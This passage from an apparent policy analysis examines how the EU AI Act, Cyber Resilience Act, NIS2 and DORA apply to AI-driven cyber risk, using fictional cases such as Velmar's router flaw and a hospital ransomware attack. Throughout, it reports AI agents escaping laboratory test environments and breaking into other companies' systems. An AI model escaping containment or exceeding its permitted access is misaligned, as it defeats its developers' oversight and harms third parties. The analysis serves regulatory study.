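The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes testing in real-world conditions from the exclusion. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. A hospital's trial of triage software on actual patients fits this definition. An agent that leaves its test environment against its developer's wishes does not fit it well, even when a real company with real customers, such as Hugging Face, is involved, because nobody planned a trial in the real world. The argument that the exclusion does not apply is therefore weak for accidents, but it would be much stronger if a developer deliberately ran the test on the open internet.

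Article 55 gives stronger support for a duty that begins before release. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its placing on the market and its use. The word "development" would seem to add little if the duty began only at release. A provider can answer that the word still has a function, because a mistake made in development, such as training on corrupted data, can cause harm after release, and the provider must deal with that risk by the time it releases the model. Both readings fit the text, so the argument for an earlier duty is plausible but not decisive.

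The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 strengthens the argument that the AI Act applies before a model's release, because that duty can arise during training. But this doesn't show that all the other duties also apply before release, since early notice could simply give officials time to prepare.

The Commission relies most on its own guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) summarises them as applying a provider's obligations throughout the model's lifecycle, from the start of the large pre-training run (the first phase of training) through all later development and use. The guidelines show how the AI Office will act, so companies have good reason to take them seriously. They carry less weight in court, because the Commission cannot widen a law by issuing guidelines.

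A middle reading would apply the lifecycle duties to a model's development only if the model eventually reaches the market. Halvard's precautions while testing a model in March would fall under the Act if it released the model in June, but not if it scrapped the model in April. This reading fits the wording of the exclusion better than the Commission's view does, but nobody could know in March whether the duties applied. It would also exempt a research model that the company never intended to sell, which is how OpenAI describes the model with the largest role at Hugging Face.

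### The Commission's position

Commission officials have not always agreed on when the rules apply. In September the Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October an official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a narrower account, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier combined the two positions in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that the law is enforceable "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the internal market.

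What conduct is illegal depends on which of these readings a court accepts. The table shows how each one applies to Halvard's test and includes the developers' reading for comparison.

| What Halvard did | Duties begin with pre-training | Duties begin when the model escapes | Duties begin at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took too few precautions before the test | Possible breach | No breach | No breach |
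| Did not report a serious incident after the escape | Possible breach | Possible breach | No breach |
| Released the model later without reassessing its risks | Possible breach | Possible breach | Possible breach |

Under the October official's version, the rules start to apply only when a model escapes, so Halvard broke no duty by building a poor test environment, which is the failure regulators most want to prevent. Regnier's version avoids this problem if the duties apply all along and the Commission waits for an effect on the market only before enforcing them. The Act gives some support for requiring a market effect, because it defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market. But the exclusion for testing contains no such requirement, and the Commission would have to explain why a model's escape ends the exclusion.

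Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Constantin reports that other lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach. Four MEPs agree that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and they consider this a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

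One of the four is Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. His opinion is politically inconvenient for the Commission, but courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a law after its adoption. When he described the AI Office's powers to Soares, he mentioned recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what the Office can do about models that have not been placed on the market.

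The Office's most powerful tool, a market ban, would not help much with an unreleased model because the model is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can always claim to have shut down the model and moved on to another. He wants regulators to specify which precautions they can demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such precautions would be more useful for testing than a market ban, provided the Commission can show that the Act covers testing.

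### Enforcement up to early December 2026

The AI Office began in late August with a general round of requests for information. Virkkunen later said, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about security and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent instructions for carrying out external evaluations. According to Constantin, one of the security questions was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

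A separate inquiry into the summer's incidents followed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) made this public on 14 October. Punto Informatico writes that the Office acted on the advice of its scientific panel. If that advice came from the panel's special meeting on 9 October, the requests were sent between then and 14 October. But the topics Punto Informatico lists are those of the August round, so it may have merged the two rounds. The European Commission confirms only that the panel met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems.

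The October requests were more detailed. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had since changed their risk assessments, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. The site reports that each company received two requests, which fits one in August and one in October, and that the replies arrived on 24 November. If the second request went out by 14 October, the companies had about six weeks to answer it.

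On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. In October, Euronews and Punto Informatico had written of an investigation, but the Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information". By early December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, found an infringement or imposed a fine.

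Preparing a case within four months of gaining the powers is fairly quick for Brussels. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed for early enforcement, predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Proceedings opened in December or January would fall within that period.

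### What a court would have to decide

If the Commission fines either company, it can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court within two months, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The process could take years. Until it ends, most companies will follow the Commission's interpretation, because ignoring it is risky.

The judges would first have to decide whether an unreleased model counts as a general-purpose AI model. If it does not, the Commission would lose on that model. Otherwise, they would have to decide whether the exclusion for testing still protects a provider once the model has reached somebody else's systems, and whether Article 55 already required precautions beforehand. Bloomberg's sources indicate that the Commission may describe the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument works only if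 the duty to assess risks applied at that stage, so the Commission would have to defend the broadest version of its view.

It would also have to show a connection with the EU. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. European developers use Hugging Face, which may be enough for an effect on the EU market. But the official asserted that effect in October, the same month the Commission was still asking both companies whether any EU organisation had suffered. The answers of 24 November may therefore matter as much as the legal theory.

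Timing could also complicate any fine, because the Commission gained its power to fine only after the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The companies could argue that a fine for what they did before 2 August would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the duties were already binding, or focus on failures that continued after that date.

The second course would probably give the Commission its safest case. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and both signed the Code, in which they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. The Commission could ask whether they applied the lessons of the summer's incidents to the models that Europeans already use. It would need to prove only that a provider that knows its models have broken into other companies must take this into account for the models it sells, not that the Act covers every experiment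 in a Californian laboratory. Even if the Commission won on that basis, developers could still argue that the AI Office has no authority over models they never release.

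## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of software makers

The flaws that unreleased models find are mostly in other companies' products, and the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates those companies. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, such as baby monitors and office programs. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers outside the EU have the same duties if they place products on its market.

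The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to look for flaws in their products, deal with those they find, and warn the authorities when attackers exploit one. It does not require products to be free of flaws, which no software maker can promise.

### What applies now and what applies from December 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in at the server that sends out its updates.

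Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must base the design of a new product on a cyber risk assessment and may not place it on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must also list the software components in the product, test it regularly and fix vulnerabilities "without delay" during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

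Most manufacturers may assess for themselves whether a product complies before they put the CE mark on it. The rules are stricter for "important" products, which include routers and many security tools. According to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, makers in the lower class of important products may assess themselves only if they have applied European harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise an outside body must assess the product. The standards were not yet available in autumn 2026, and if they come late, many router makers will be looking for an assessor at the same time.

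The Act's biggest gap is products that people already own. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 generally come under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. The exception is the reporting duty, which covers products of any age and continues after support ends. If attackers exploit a router from 2021, its maker must tell the authorities, but the Act does not require it to write a fix. The Act therefore does little about old software, which the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis saw as the main risk.

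### One flaw, from first attack to fix

Velmar, a fictional router maker, has its headquarters in Vienna, but its engineers in Brno make the decisions about product security. In January 2027, a criminal uses an AI model to search the router's software and finds a flaw in the login page.

| Date | Event | Velmar's duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | The model finds the flaw | None |
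| Tuesday 12 January | The criminal exploits it for the first time | None, because Velmar does not know |
| Friday 15 January, 16:30 | A customer reports strange processes on several routers | Assess the report immediately |
| Friday 15 January, 18:00 | Velmar is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a flaw in its router | Deadlines start; inform affected users |
| Saturday 16 January, 18:00 | | Early warning due (24 hours) |
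| Monday 18 January, 18:00 | | Fuller notification due (72 hours) |
| Wednesday 27 January | Velmar releases a fix | |
| Wednesday 10 February | | Final report due (14 days after the fix) |
| Wednesday 3 March | A hospital installs the fix | None; the hospital's duties come from NIS2 |

For a severe incident, the final report would be due one month after the 72-hour notification.

The early warning can be short. It has to identify the member states where the router is available, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Velmar sends it to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where it mainly makes its product security decisions. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) suggests this will usually be an engineering site rather than a head office, so Velmar should choose the Czech team over the Austrian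 one. That team forwards the notification to its counterparts in the other countries where the router is available, and ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time.

The hospital's router stayed vulnerable for 50 days after the first exploitation, and faster reporting would have made little difference for most of that time. But a report can help before a fix exists. National teams could advise operators on Saturday night to block internet access to the login page, eleven days before Velmar has a fix.

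Companies have some influence over when their deadlines start, because a manufacturer that reads its messages at weekends gets an earlier deadline than one that does not. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* summarises the Commission's guidance, under which a manufacturer is "aware" once an immediate first assessment makes it sufficiently certain that someone is exploiting its product. It need not have found the cause or the attacker. The rules do not require weekend staffing, and an unnoticed message that arrives outside business hours does not start the reporting period. If the customer had written at 20:00 on Friday and nobody had read the message until Monday morning, the early warning would have been due on Tuesday.

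In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance company Copla, advises manufacturers to put someone on call. He also recommends keeping a register of every product version still in use, because a maker can't warn customers it doesn't know about. The Act does not go that far, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers need not search their older products for problems and must report only those they learn of.

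Software makers that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. Velmar would therefore deal with those authorities rather than the AI Office.

### The reporting platform's first months

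Manufacturers file notifications through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA built and runs. It opened on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. Only a week earlier, ENISA had published the list of national teams that receive the notifications, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026).

Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the platform's first version as an English-language web form that doesn't accept data submitted by a company's own software. Manufacturers must file each event separately. If they pick the wrong national team, they may have to start again, and at the launch neither ENISA nor the Commission had published detailed criteria for choosing one.

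This is tolerable for a company that files twice a year. It would be much less tolerable if attackers used a model to exploit fifteen flaws across Velmar's product range in one week, because the engineers who should be writing fixes would have to complete fifteen sets of forms. In the Action Plan, the European Commission wants ENISA to make sure the platform can cope with AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

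It is hard to judge whether the platform has shortened response times, because ENISA does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received. After the attacks on refrigeration systems at the start of November, ENISA, the Commission and Europol reminded manufacturers of their duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The reminder may have been routine, or the three bodies may not have received reports they expected.

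ENISA is responsible for protecting the database of notifications, which is an obvious target for spies because it contains flaws that attackers are already using, some of which have no fix yet. In exceptional cases, a national team may delay sharing a notification with other national teams, under conditions the Commission set in December 2025.

### If nobody has exploited the flaw

Now suppose an honest researcher's model finds the same flaw on 11 January, and the researcher emails Velmar. Nobody has used the flaw in an attack, so Velmar does not have to report it. Until December 2027, the Act does not require Velmar to fix it either. From then on, Velmar would have to fix the flaw without delay in products the Act covers and publish information about it once a fix is available.

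Security researchers and manufacturers rely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and both agree when to publish. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026) describes how this works in Austria. The researcher first reports the flaw to the company's designated contact. If the company does not answer, the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can mediate, and researchers may approach it anonymously. Publication should wait until users can install a fix.

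This arrangement depends on secrecy, which is hard to keep when several people can find the same flaw with the same model. In November, governments took pages offline because of PHP flaws, and media reports suggest that details of those flaws had leaked before the security updates came out.

Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory test and breaks into a company through a router may have no malicious person behind it. Velmar could therefore argue that the vulnerability was not actively exploited, although it might still have to report a severe incident, for which the Act requires no malice. The Commission could settle this by issuing guidance that treats any unauthorised exploitation as reportable.

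### When findings arrive faster than fixes

Suppose that Velmar's engineers can fix 40 flaws a month and learn of 30, so they keep up. Then researchers and customers start using frontier models, and the number of genuine flaws they report rises to 100 a month. The backlog now grows by 60 a month and reaches 720 after a year. If the engineers fix flaws in the order they arrive, one reported at the end of that year will wait 18 months (720 ÷ 40). If Velmar doubles its output to 80 fixes a month, the backlog still grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year.

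The size of the backlog matters less if Velmar can tell which flaws are dangerous. If attackers are likely to use only five of each month's 100 flaws, the engineers can fix those five first and leave the rest for later without much harm. The high rate of discovery may also be temporary. If the router's software contains 1,500 flaws and Velmar adds no new ones, researchers will have found them all after 15 months at this rate. The worst period would be the beginning, when models are finding flaws that have built up over years and attackers can run the same search.

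Real figures from 2026 cover the discovery of flaws much better than their repair. In *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the Spanish security company Alias Robotics cites a study from March in which an AI agent discovered 38 vulnerabilities in a single robotic lawn mower and a way to reach more than 267 of the machines. He also cites CyberGym, a 2025 test on 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The best AI systems succeeded only about 20% of the time, yet the researchers found 34 previously unknown flaws and 18 old fixes that were incomplete. He does not report how many of these flaws the makers have since repaired.

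The closest evidence on repairing vulnerabilities comes from contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep the systems running and stop every intrusion, as a hospital would want. The contests leave out much of what slows repair in practice, such as testing a fix on 30 versions of a router and persuading customers to install it.

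Manufacturers report only flaws that attackers have already used, so the new platform will not fill this gap in the evidence. To find out whether the backlog is growing, ENISA could ask large manufacturers each year how many reports of flaws they received, how many of those came from AI tools and how many flaws they fixed.

### Open source software

Other people wrote most of the code in Velmar's router. Like nearly every manufacturer, Velmar uses open source components, which anyone may use and change for free. According to the Action Plan, 98% of codebases contain some. Unpaid volunteers maintain many of these components. Suppose one volunteer receives 50 AI-written reports a month, of which 40 are wrong, and needs an hour to check each. Checking them all would take 50 hours a month, more than a full working week, before any repair starts.

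The Act largely spares volunteers who do not make money from their software, because it does not count them as manufacturers. Organisations that give lasting support to open source projects meant for commercial use, such as some foundations, count as "stewards". They have lighter duties than manufacturers, and authorities cannot fine them. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, from 11 December 2027, report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

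Legislators were right to exempt volunteers, since many would stop if they faced fines for work they give away. Responsibility falls on Velmar, which earns money from the component. Once the Act applies in full, Velmar must check the components it builds into its products, report any flaw it finds to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. The weakness is that 200 manufacturers may depend on one maintainer and each wait for another to pay for the repair.

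The Commission's planned Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign is meant to help with this. ENISA will draw up a preliminary list of components important to critical infrastructure, then match their maintainers with sponsors, which could be member states, manufacturers or operators such as power companies. Sponsors would lend skilled people or provide AI models and tools. ENISA will also set up a catalogue of AI-powered services for repairing open source software. The Commission scheduled a first pilot for the last quarter of 2026. It separately plans a Grand Challenge, a competition to develop an AI system that helps security teams repair flaws.

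Skilled people are probably the most useful thing a sponsor can offer, because more scanning alone would just give the volunteer more reports to handle. But sponsorship is voluntary, so the campaign may help famous projects more than an obscure component that a thousand routers contain. ENISA could reduce this risk by choosing components based on how widely manufacturers use them, and by asking sponsors to stay for several years.

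### Whether the Act covers AI models and agents

An AI company can also be a software maker, but whether its product comes under the Act depends on how it supplies it.

A model that customers use only through a website or their own programs is a cloud service, and Penningtons Manches Cooper write that standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act. But an app is a product, so if the company also offers one, the Act covers it. The Act also covers remote processing that the app needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had others design it. It therefore probably covers the servers behind an AI company's phone app. If Velmar rents another company's general-purpose model for a help function in its router, the Act probably doesn't cover that model, because nobody designed it on Velmar's behalf.

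Downloadable models are harder to classify because the Act defines software as computer code, whereas a model's parameters are numbers that need a separate program to run them. A company that sells the parameters and the program together as an offline assistant is clearly selling software, but it is unclear whether the parameters alone count as software.

AI security agents are the easiest case. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, describe a monitoring product from the Cypriot company Clone Systems in which a language model chooses how to respond to an attack. They place it in the lower of the Act's two classes of important products and plan to assess it themselves. This is the company's own view, and the plan to self-assess is optimistic because it depends on standards that did not yet exist. The risks they list include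 attackers manipulating the agent's instructions and the agent using high-level permissions to take unsafe actions.

Even where the Cyber Resilience Act applies to an AI product, it mainly protects the product and its users from attackers. An AI agent built for hacking could meet its requirements if the agent is well secured against attack. Limits on what the agent can do to others fall under the AI Act, if that law covers its model.

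### The argument of *Certifying Ghosts*

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Cyber Resilience Act will be out of date on the day it fully applies. The Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text mentions AI only when it refers to the AI Act. He objects that the Act certifies a product at one moment, while the product's security now changes from week to week. He accepts that manufacturers can handle more reports by prioritizing them.

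A camera could pass its assessment in March with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and in April someone could run a new agent on it, for around $100 an attempt, and find a flaw that was there all along. Because the camera hasn't changed, the manufacturer does not have to assess it again, and the CE mark stays. Mayoral-Vilches is right about this, and a buyer who reads the mark as proof of security would be mistaken. But during the support period, the manufacturer must keep testing the camera and fix the April flaw. Mayoral-Vilches's objection is therefore strongest for products whose support has ended or whose owners rarely update them.

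He also argues that manufacturers can no longer fix flaws in time. In a dataset of 3,549 exploited vulnerabilities, the median time between publication of a flaw and its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021 and zero in 2025. He acknowledges that most of the fall came before AI agents were of much use to attackers, and that the data cover only flaws that someone exploited, under 1% of the total. A similar result from the EU's own vulnerability database adds little evidence, since 1,628 of its 1,632 entries also appear in the American catalogue.

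The figures show that waiting for a monthly update is dangerous once attackers are interested in a flaw, but not that the race is "unwinnable", as he puts it. A fix that arrives after the first attack still protects everyone the attackers have not reached. In the Velmar case, a fix could still help the hospital, though it was too late for the first victim.

If manufacturers cannot fix every flaw, they need to know which to fix first. Mayoral-Vilches claims that the usual scores for severity and likelihood of exploitation no longer help, because the flaws with high scores are not the ones that attackers use soonest. But his data contain only exploited flaws, so his test cannot show whether a score separates the few flaws that attackers will use from the many they won't. A score meant for that purpose could work well without predicting which flaws attackers will use first.

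As a remedy, Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous certification, in which an AI agent keeps attacking the product and repairing the flaws it finds. In trials on two robots, a defensive agent cut the attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on the lawn mower. Alias Robotics sells that defensive product, so independent testers should repeat the trials before legislators rely on them. Mayoral-Vilches also warns that such an agent gives attackers a new target.

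A smaller change would achieve much of what he wants. The Act already requires regular tests, and the Commission could state in guidance that a test counts only if it uses tools about as capable as the ones attackers can easily get. Manufacturers would then have to test their products again when a much stronger model comes out, without a new law or certificate.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

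The Cyber Resilience Act does not compensate victims of an attack, but the new Product Liability Directive may, if the product was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, so it covers hosted AI services that the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out.

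Only individuals can claim. They can recover losses from death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of data they do not use for work. If an attacker exploits a flaw in Velmar's home router and wipes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. A hospital that loses a week's income has no claim, but a patient injured because the hospital's systems are down might have one.

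Velmar is still liable when a criminal did the damage, if a defect in its router contributed. It is also liable if the defect comes from the lack of a security update that it could have supplied. Unless national law removes this defence, Velmar can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Frontier models weaken that defence, because a manufacturer will struggle to call a flaw undiscoverable when any customer can find it in an afternoon with a model on general sale. The court would then consider what Velmar could have found, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act bars only flaws that are known when a product enters the market. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to search their own products with the best tools available, which is close to what Mayoral-Vilches wants from certification.

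The strength of that reason will depend on how many victims can prove their case. The family has to show that the router was defective and that the attacker came in through it, which usually takes an expert and records that the family does not have. Judges can order Velmar to disclose evidence. If the family shows that the router breaches mandatory safety requirements that protect against that kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless Velmar proves otherwise. But few people will sue over lost photographs alone. Claims are more likely after an attack that injures someone, or one that harms so many households that consumer organisations bring a case together.

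## What NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Solidarity Act require of operators and states

In the Velmar example, the router maker released its fix on 27 January 2027 and a hospital installed it on 3 March. NIS2 makes the hospital responsible for that 35-day delay. DORA places similar duties on banks, and the Cyber Solidarity Act lets governments get outside help when an attack is too big for one country.

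### Whom NIS2 binds

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), better known as NIS2, covers 18 sectors. Eleven are "of high criticality", including energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and public administration. The other seven include food, chemicals, postal services and parts of manufacturing.

The directive generally covers organisations in these sectors that are at least medium-sized. This means at least 50 employees, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million, according to *NIS2 in Deutschland* by the software company GitLab. The directive also covers some organisations of any size, such as telecoms operators or a country's only supplier of an essential service. Each member state decides whether to include local authorities and universities. Public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement are exempt.

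NIS2's sector definitions can exclude organisations that most people would expect to be covered. The food sector covers businesses engaged in wholesale distribution and industrial production, so a supermarket chain that only sells to shoppers appears to fall outside the directive, even though supermarket refrigeration was attacked in the autumn. Large chains often have a wholesale arm, which may bring them within its scope.

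NIS2 classifies organisations as "essential" or "important", depending largely on their sector and size. A hospital with 250 employees is essential, while a car maker with 5,000 is normally only important because its sector is on the directive's second list. Both must take the same kinds of security measures, but authorities can inspect an essential organisation at any time, including through random checks. They act against an important one only when they have some indication that it is breaking the rules.

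### Security measures, managers and fines

Article 21 of NIS2 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the organisation's size. They must include backups, access controls, staff training, plans for handling incidents, checks on suppliers and a way of dealing with vulnerabilities. The directive sets no deadline for operators to install fixes.

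Managers must approve and oversee the cybersecurity measures and attend training, and they can be held liable if the organisation breaks Article 21. If an essential company ignores an authority's orders and then misses a further deadline, the authority can ask a court to bar the chief executive from managing the company until it complies. This sanction does not apply to public administration bodies.

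Each state must set the maximum fine for essential organisations at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important organisations, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. States may exempt public administration bodies from fines.

### A hospital under attack

Suppose the hospital is in Linz and has 1,200 employees. Austria's law implementing NIS2 took effect on 1 October 2026, according to WAM's *Austria's new cybersecurity law to take effect on Thursday* (2026). A criminal group directs an AI agent at organisations that have not yet updated their Velmar routers. Once inside the hospital's network, the agent finds a password in an old configuration file, uses it to reach an administrator's account and looks for the patient records.

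| Date | Event | Hospital's duty under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 27 January | Velmar releases the fix | Deal with the vulnerability; no fixed deadline |
| Saturday 27 February, 02:00 | The agent enters through the router | None to report, because the hospital does not know |
| 03:10 | Monitoring software flags a strange login, but nobody reads the alert | |
| 05:00 | The agent encrypts the patient records | |
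| 06:00 | A technician confirms the attack; ambulances go elsewhere | Reporting deadlines start |
| Sunday 28 February, 06:00 | | Early warning due (24 hours) |
| Tuesday 2 March, 06:00 | | Fuller notification due (72 hours) |
| Wednesday 3 March | The hospital installs the fix | |
| Friday 2 April | | Final report due (one month after the notification) |

In the early warning, the hospital says whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. The national CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the hospital asks for it. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of the damage and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report explains the probable cause and what the hospital has done about it. If the hospital is still dealing with the attack on 2 April, it sends a progress report then, and the final report within a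 month of when it finishes dealing with the attack.

The alert at 03:10 could cause a dispute about when the deadlines began. Under the directive, they run from when the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident. Mondaq's *Cybersäkerhetslagen* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty in Sweden, where detailed rules count from when somebody has "identified" the incident as significant, and warns organisations not to use internal classification steps to postpone the deadline. An incident is also significant if it is merely *capable* of causing severe disruption. So if the technician had read the alert and found an intruder with administrator rights, the hospital would probably have had to report even if it had stopped the encryption.

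The attack took three hours and the first report is due after 24, so reporting cannot save this hospital, but it is meant to help the next one. If a human team needs a week for each hospital, a warning sent within a day reaches the second hospital in time. But if the group runs 20 copies of its agent on the same night, all 20 attacks may be over before the first warning is due.

### What DORA adds for banks

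Financial institutions covered by DORA follow its rules on risk management and incident reporting instead of those in NIS2, according to the NIS2 preamble. DORA's rules on testing institutions and on their suppliers go further than those in NIS2.

The most demanding test is threat-led penetration testing. Testers study which criminals or states are likely to attack a particular bank and how those attackers work, then imitate them on the bank's live systems without most of its security staff knowing. Institutions that authorities select for this testing must repeat it at least every three years, unless their authority sets a different interval. A bank that completed a test in January 2026, before Mythos, might not face another until January 2029. Supervisors could order earlier tests for the most important banks, with testers who use current AI models.

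DORA also gives the EU direct oversight of some technology suppliers. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a supplier as critical if many institutions depend on it for important functions and could not easily replace it. They can then inspect the supplier and make recommendations. If it refuses to cooperate, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

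An AI developer could be designated a critical supplier under DORA. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA, so all the related duties on testing, reporting and supplier oversight apply. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Banks often use models through those cloud services, so the authorities already oversee part of the supply chain.

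Designating a developer under DORA would make most sense if banks used its model every day to approve loans or watch for fraud. A bank that uses a frontier model once a quarter to search its own code may depend on it much less under DORA's criteria, even if the results are valuable. Designation would not require a developer to sell its model to any bank.

Shelby's main concern is failures that tools for detecting outages miss. For example, a supplier might replace the model behind a bank's security monitoring with a version that still answers on time but misses more intrusions. Shelby recommends monitoring the quality of a model's answers as well as its availability, and having a fallback for important services. A bank could check quality by planting a few harmless test intrusions each week and counting how many the model catches.

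After Mythos, the clearest demands on banks came from outside the EU. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. According to Shelby, it reinforced their existing expectations of firms on governance, vulnerability management, supplier oversight and recovery from AI-enabled attacks. In its July Action Plan, the European Commission asked financial institutions and other critical operators to prepare for larger and more frequent attacks and to install fixes faster. It also told member states to consider advanced AI in their supervisory work. Both the British and EU requests rely on existing rules.

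### Whether NIS2 binds AI developers

AI development is not one of the 18 sectors, so a developer such as Halvard, the fictional company from the AI Act example, comes under NIS2 only if it also does something on the list. The most likely activity is cloud computing, which the directive defines as a digital service that customers can manage on demand and reach remotely, using a shared pool of computing resources that expands and contracts as needed. The preamble includes software as a service. Halvard's customers open an account, send requests over the internet and share its chips with thousands of others, so its hosted model very probably qualifies. Halvard would then be an essential organisation if it has 250 employees.

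Other activities could bring a developer under NIS2. If Halvard's staff use the model to scan a hospital's network under contract, the company is probably a managed security service provider. A laboratory with nothing to sell yet might be a "research organisation", though it would have to carry out activities in the EU to be covered. NIS2 defines a research organisation as one whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use.

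Halvard's duties under NIS2 depend on which country supervises it. A cloud provider answers to the EU state where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, it answers to the EU state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that cannot be determined, the one where it has the most employees. Suppose that Halvard runs security from California and has its largest European office in Dublin. Ireland then supervises it, but Ireland had not yet put NIS2 into national law when its government last gave a timetable, and a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until the Irish law takes effect, Halvard may have no enforceable duties under NIS2 anywhere in the EU.

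A company that NIS2 already covers as a cloud provider must protect the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those that serve customers. That should include the computers on which Halvard trains its models and stores their parameters. Running an in-house data centre does not bring a company under the directive.

NIS2 is about keeping Halvard's systems secure and its service running. It does not regulate what the model can do, whom Halvard allows to use it, or the release of its parameters for download. In digital sectors, an outage of 20 or 30 minutes can be reportable, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). Halvard might therefore have to report a short outage, but it is unclear whether it would have to report that one of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company. Article 23 requires providers to report incidents that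 significantly affect their own services, and Halvard's services may run normally during such a break-in. But the same article treats considerable damage to others as a sign that an incident is significant, so an authority could reasonably ask for a report.

### How many states are late

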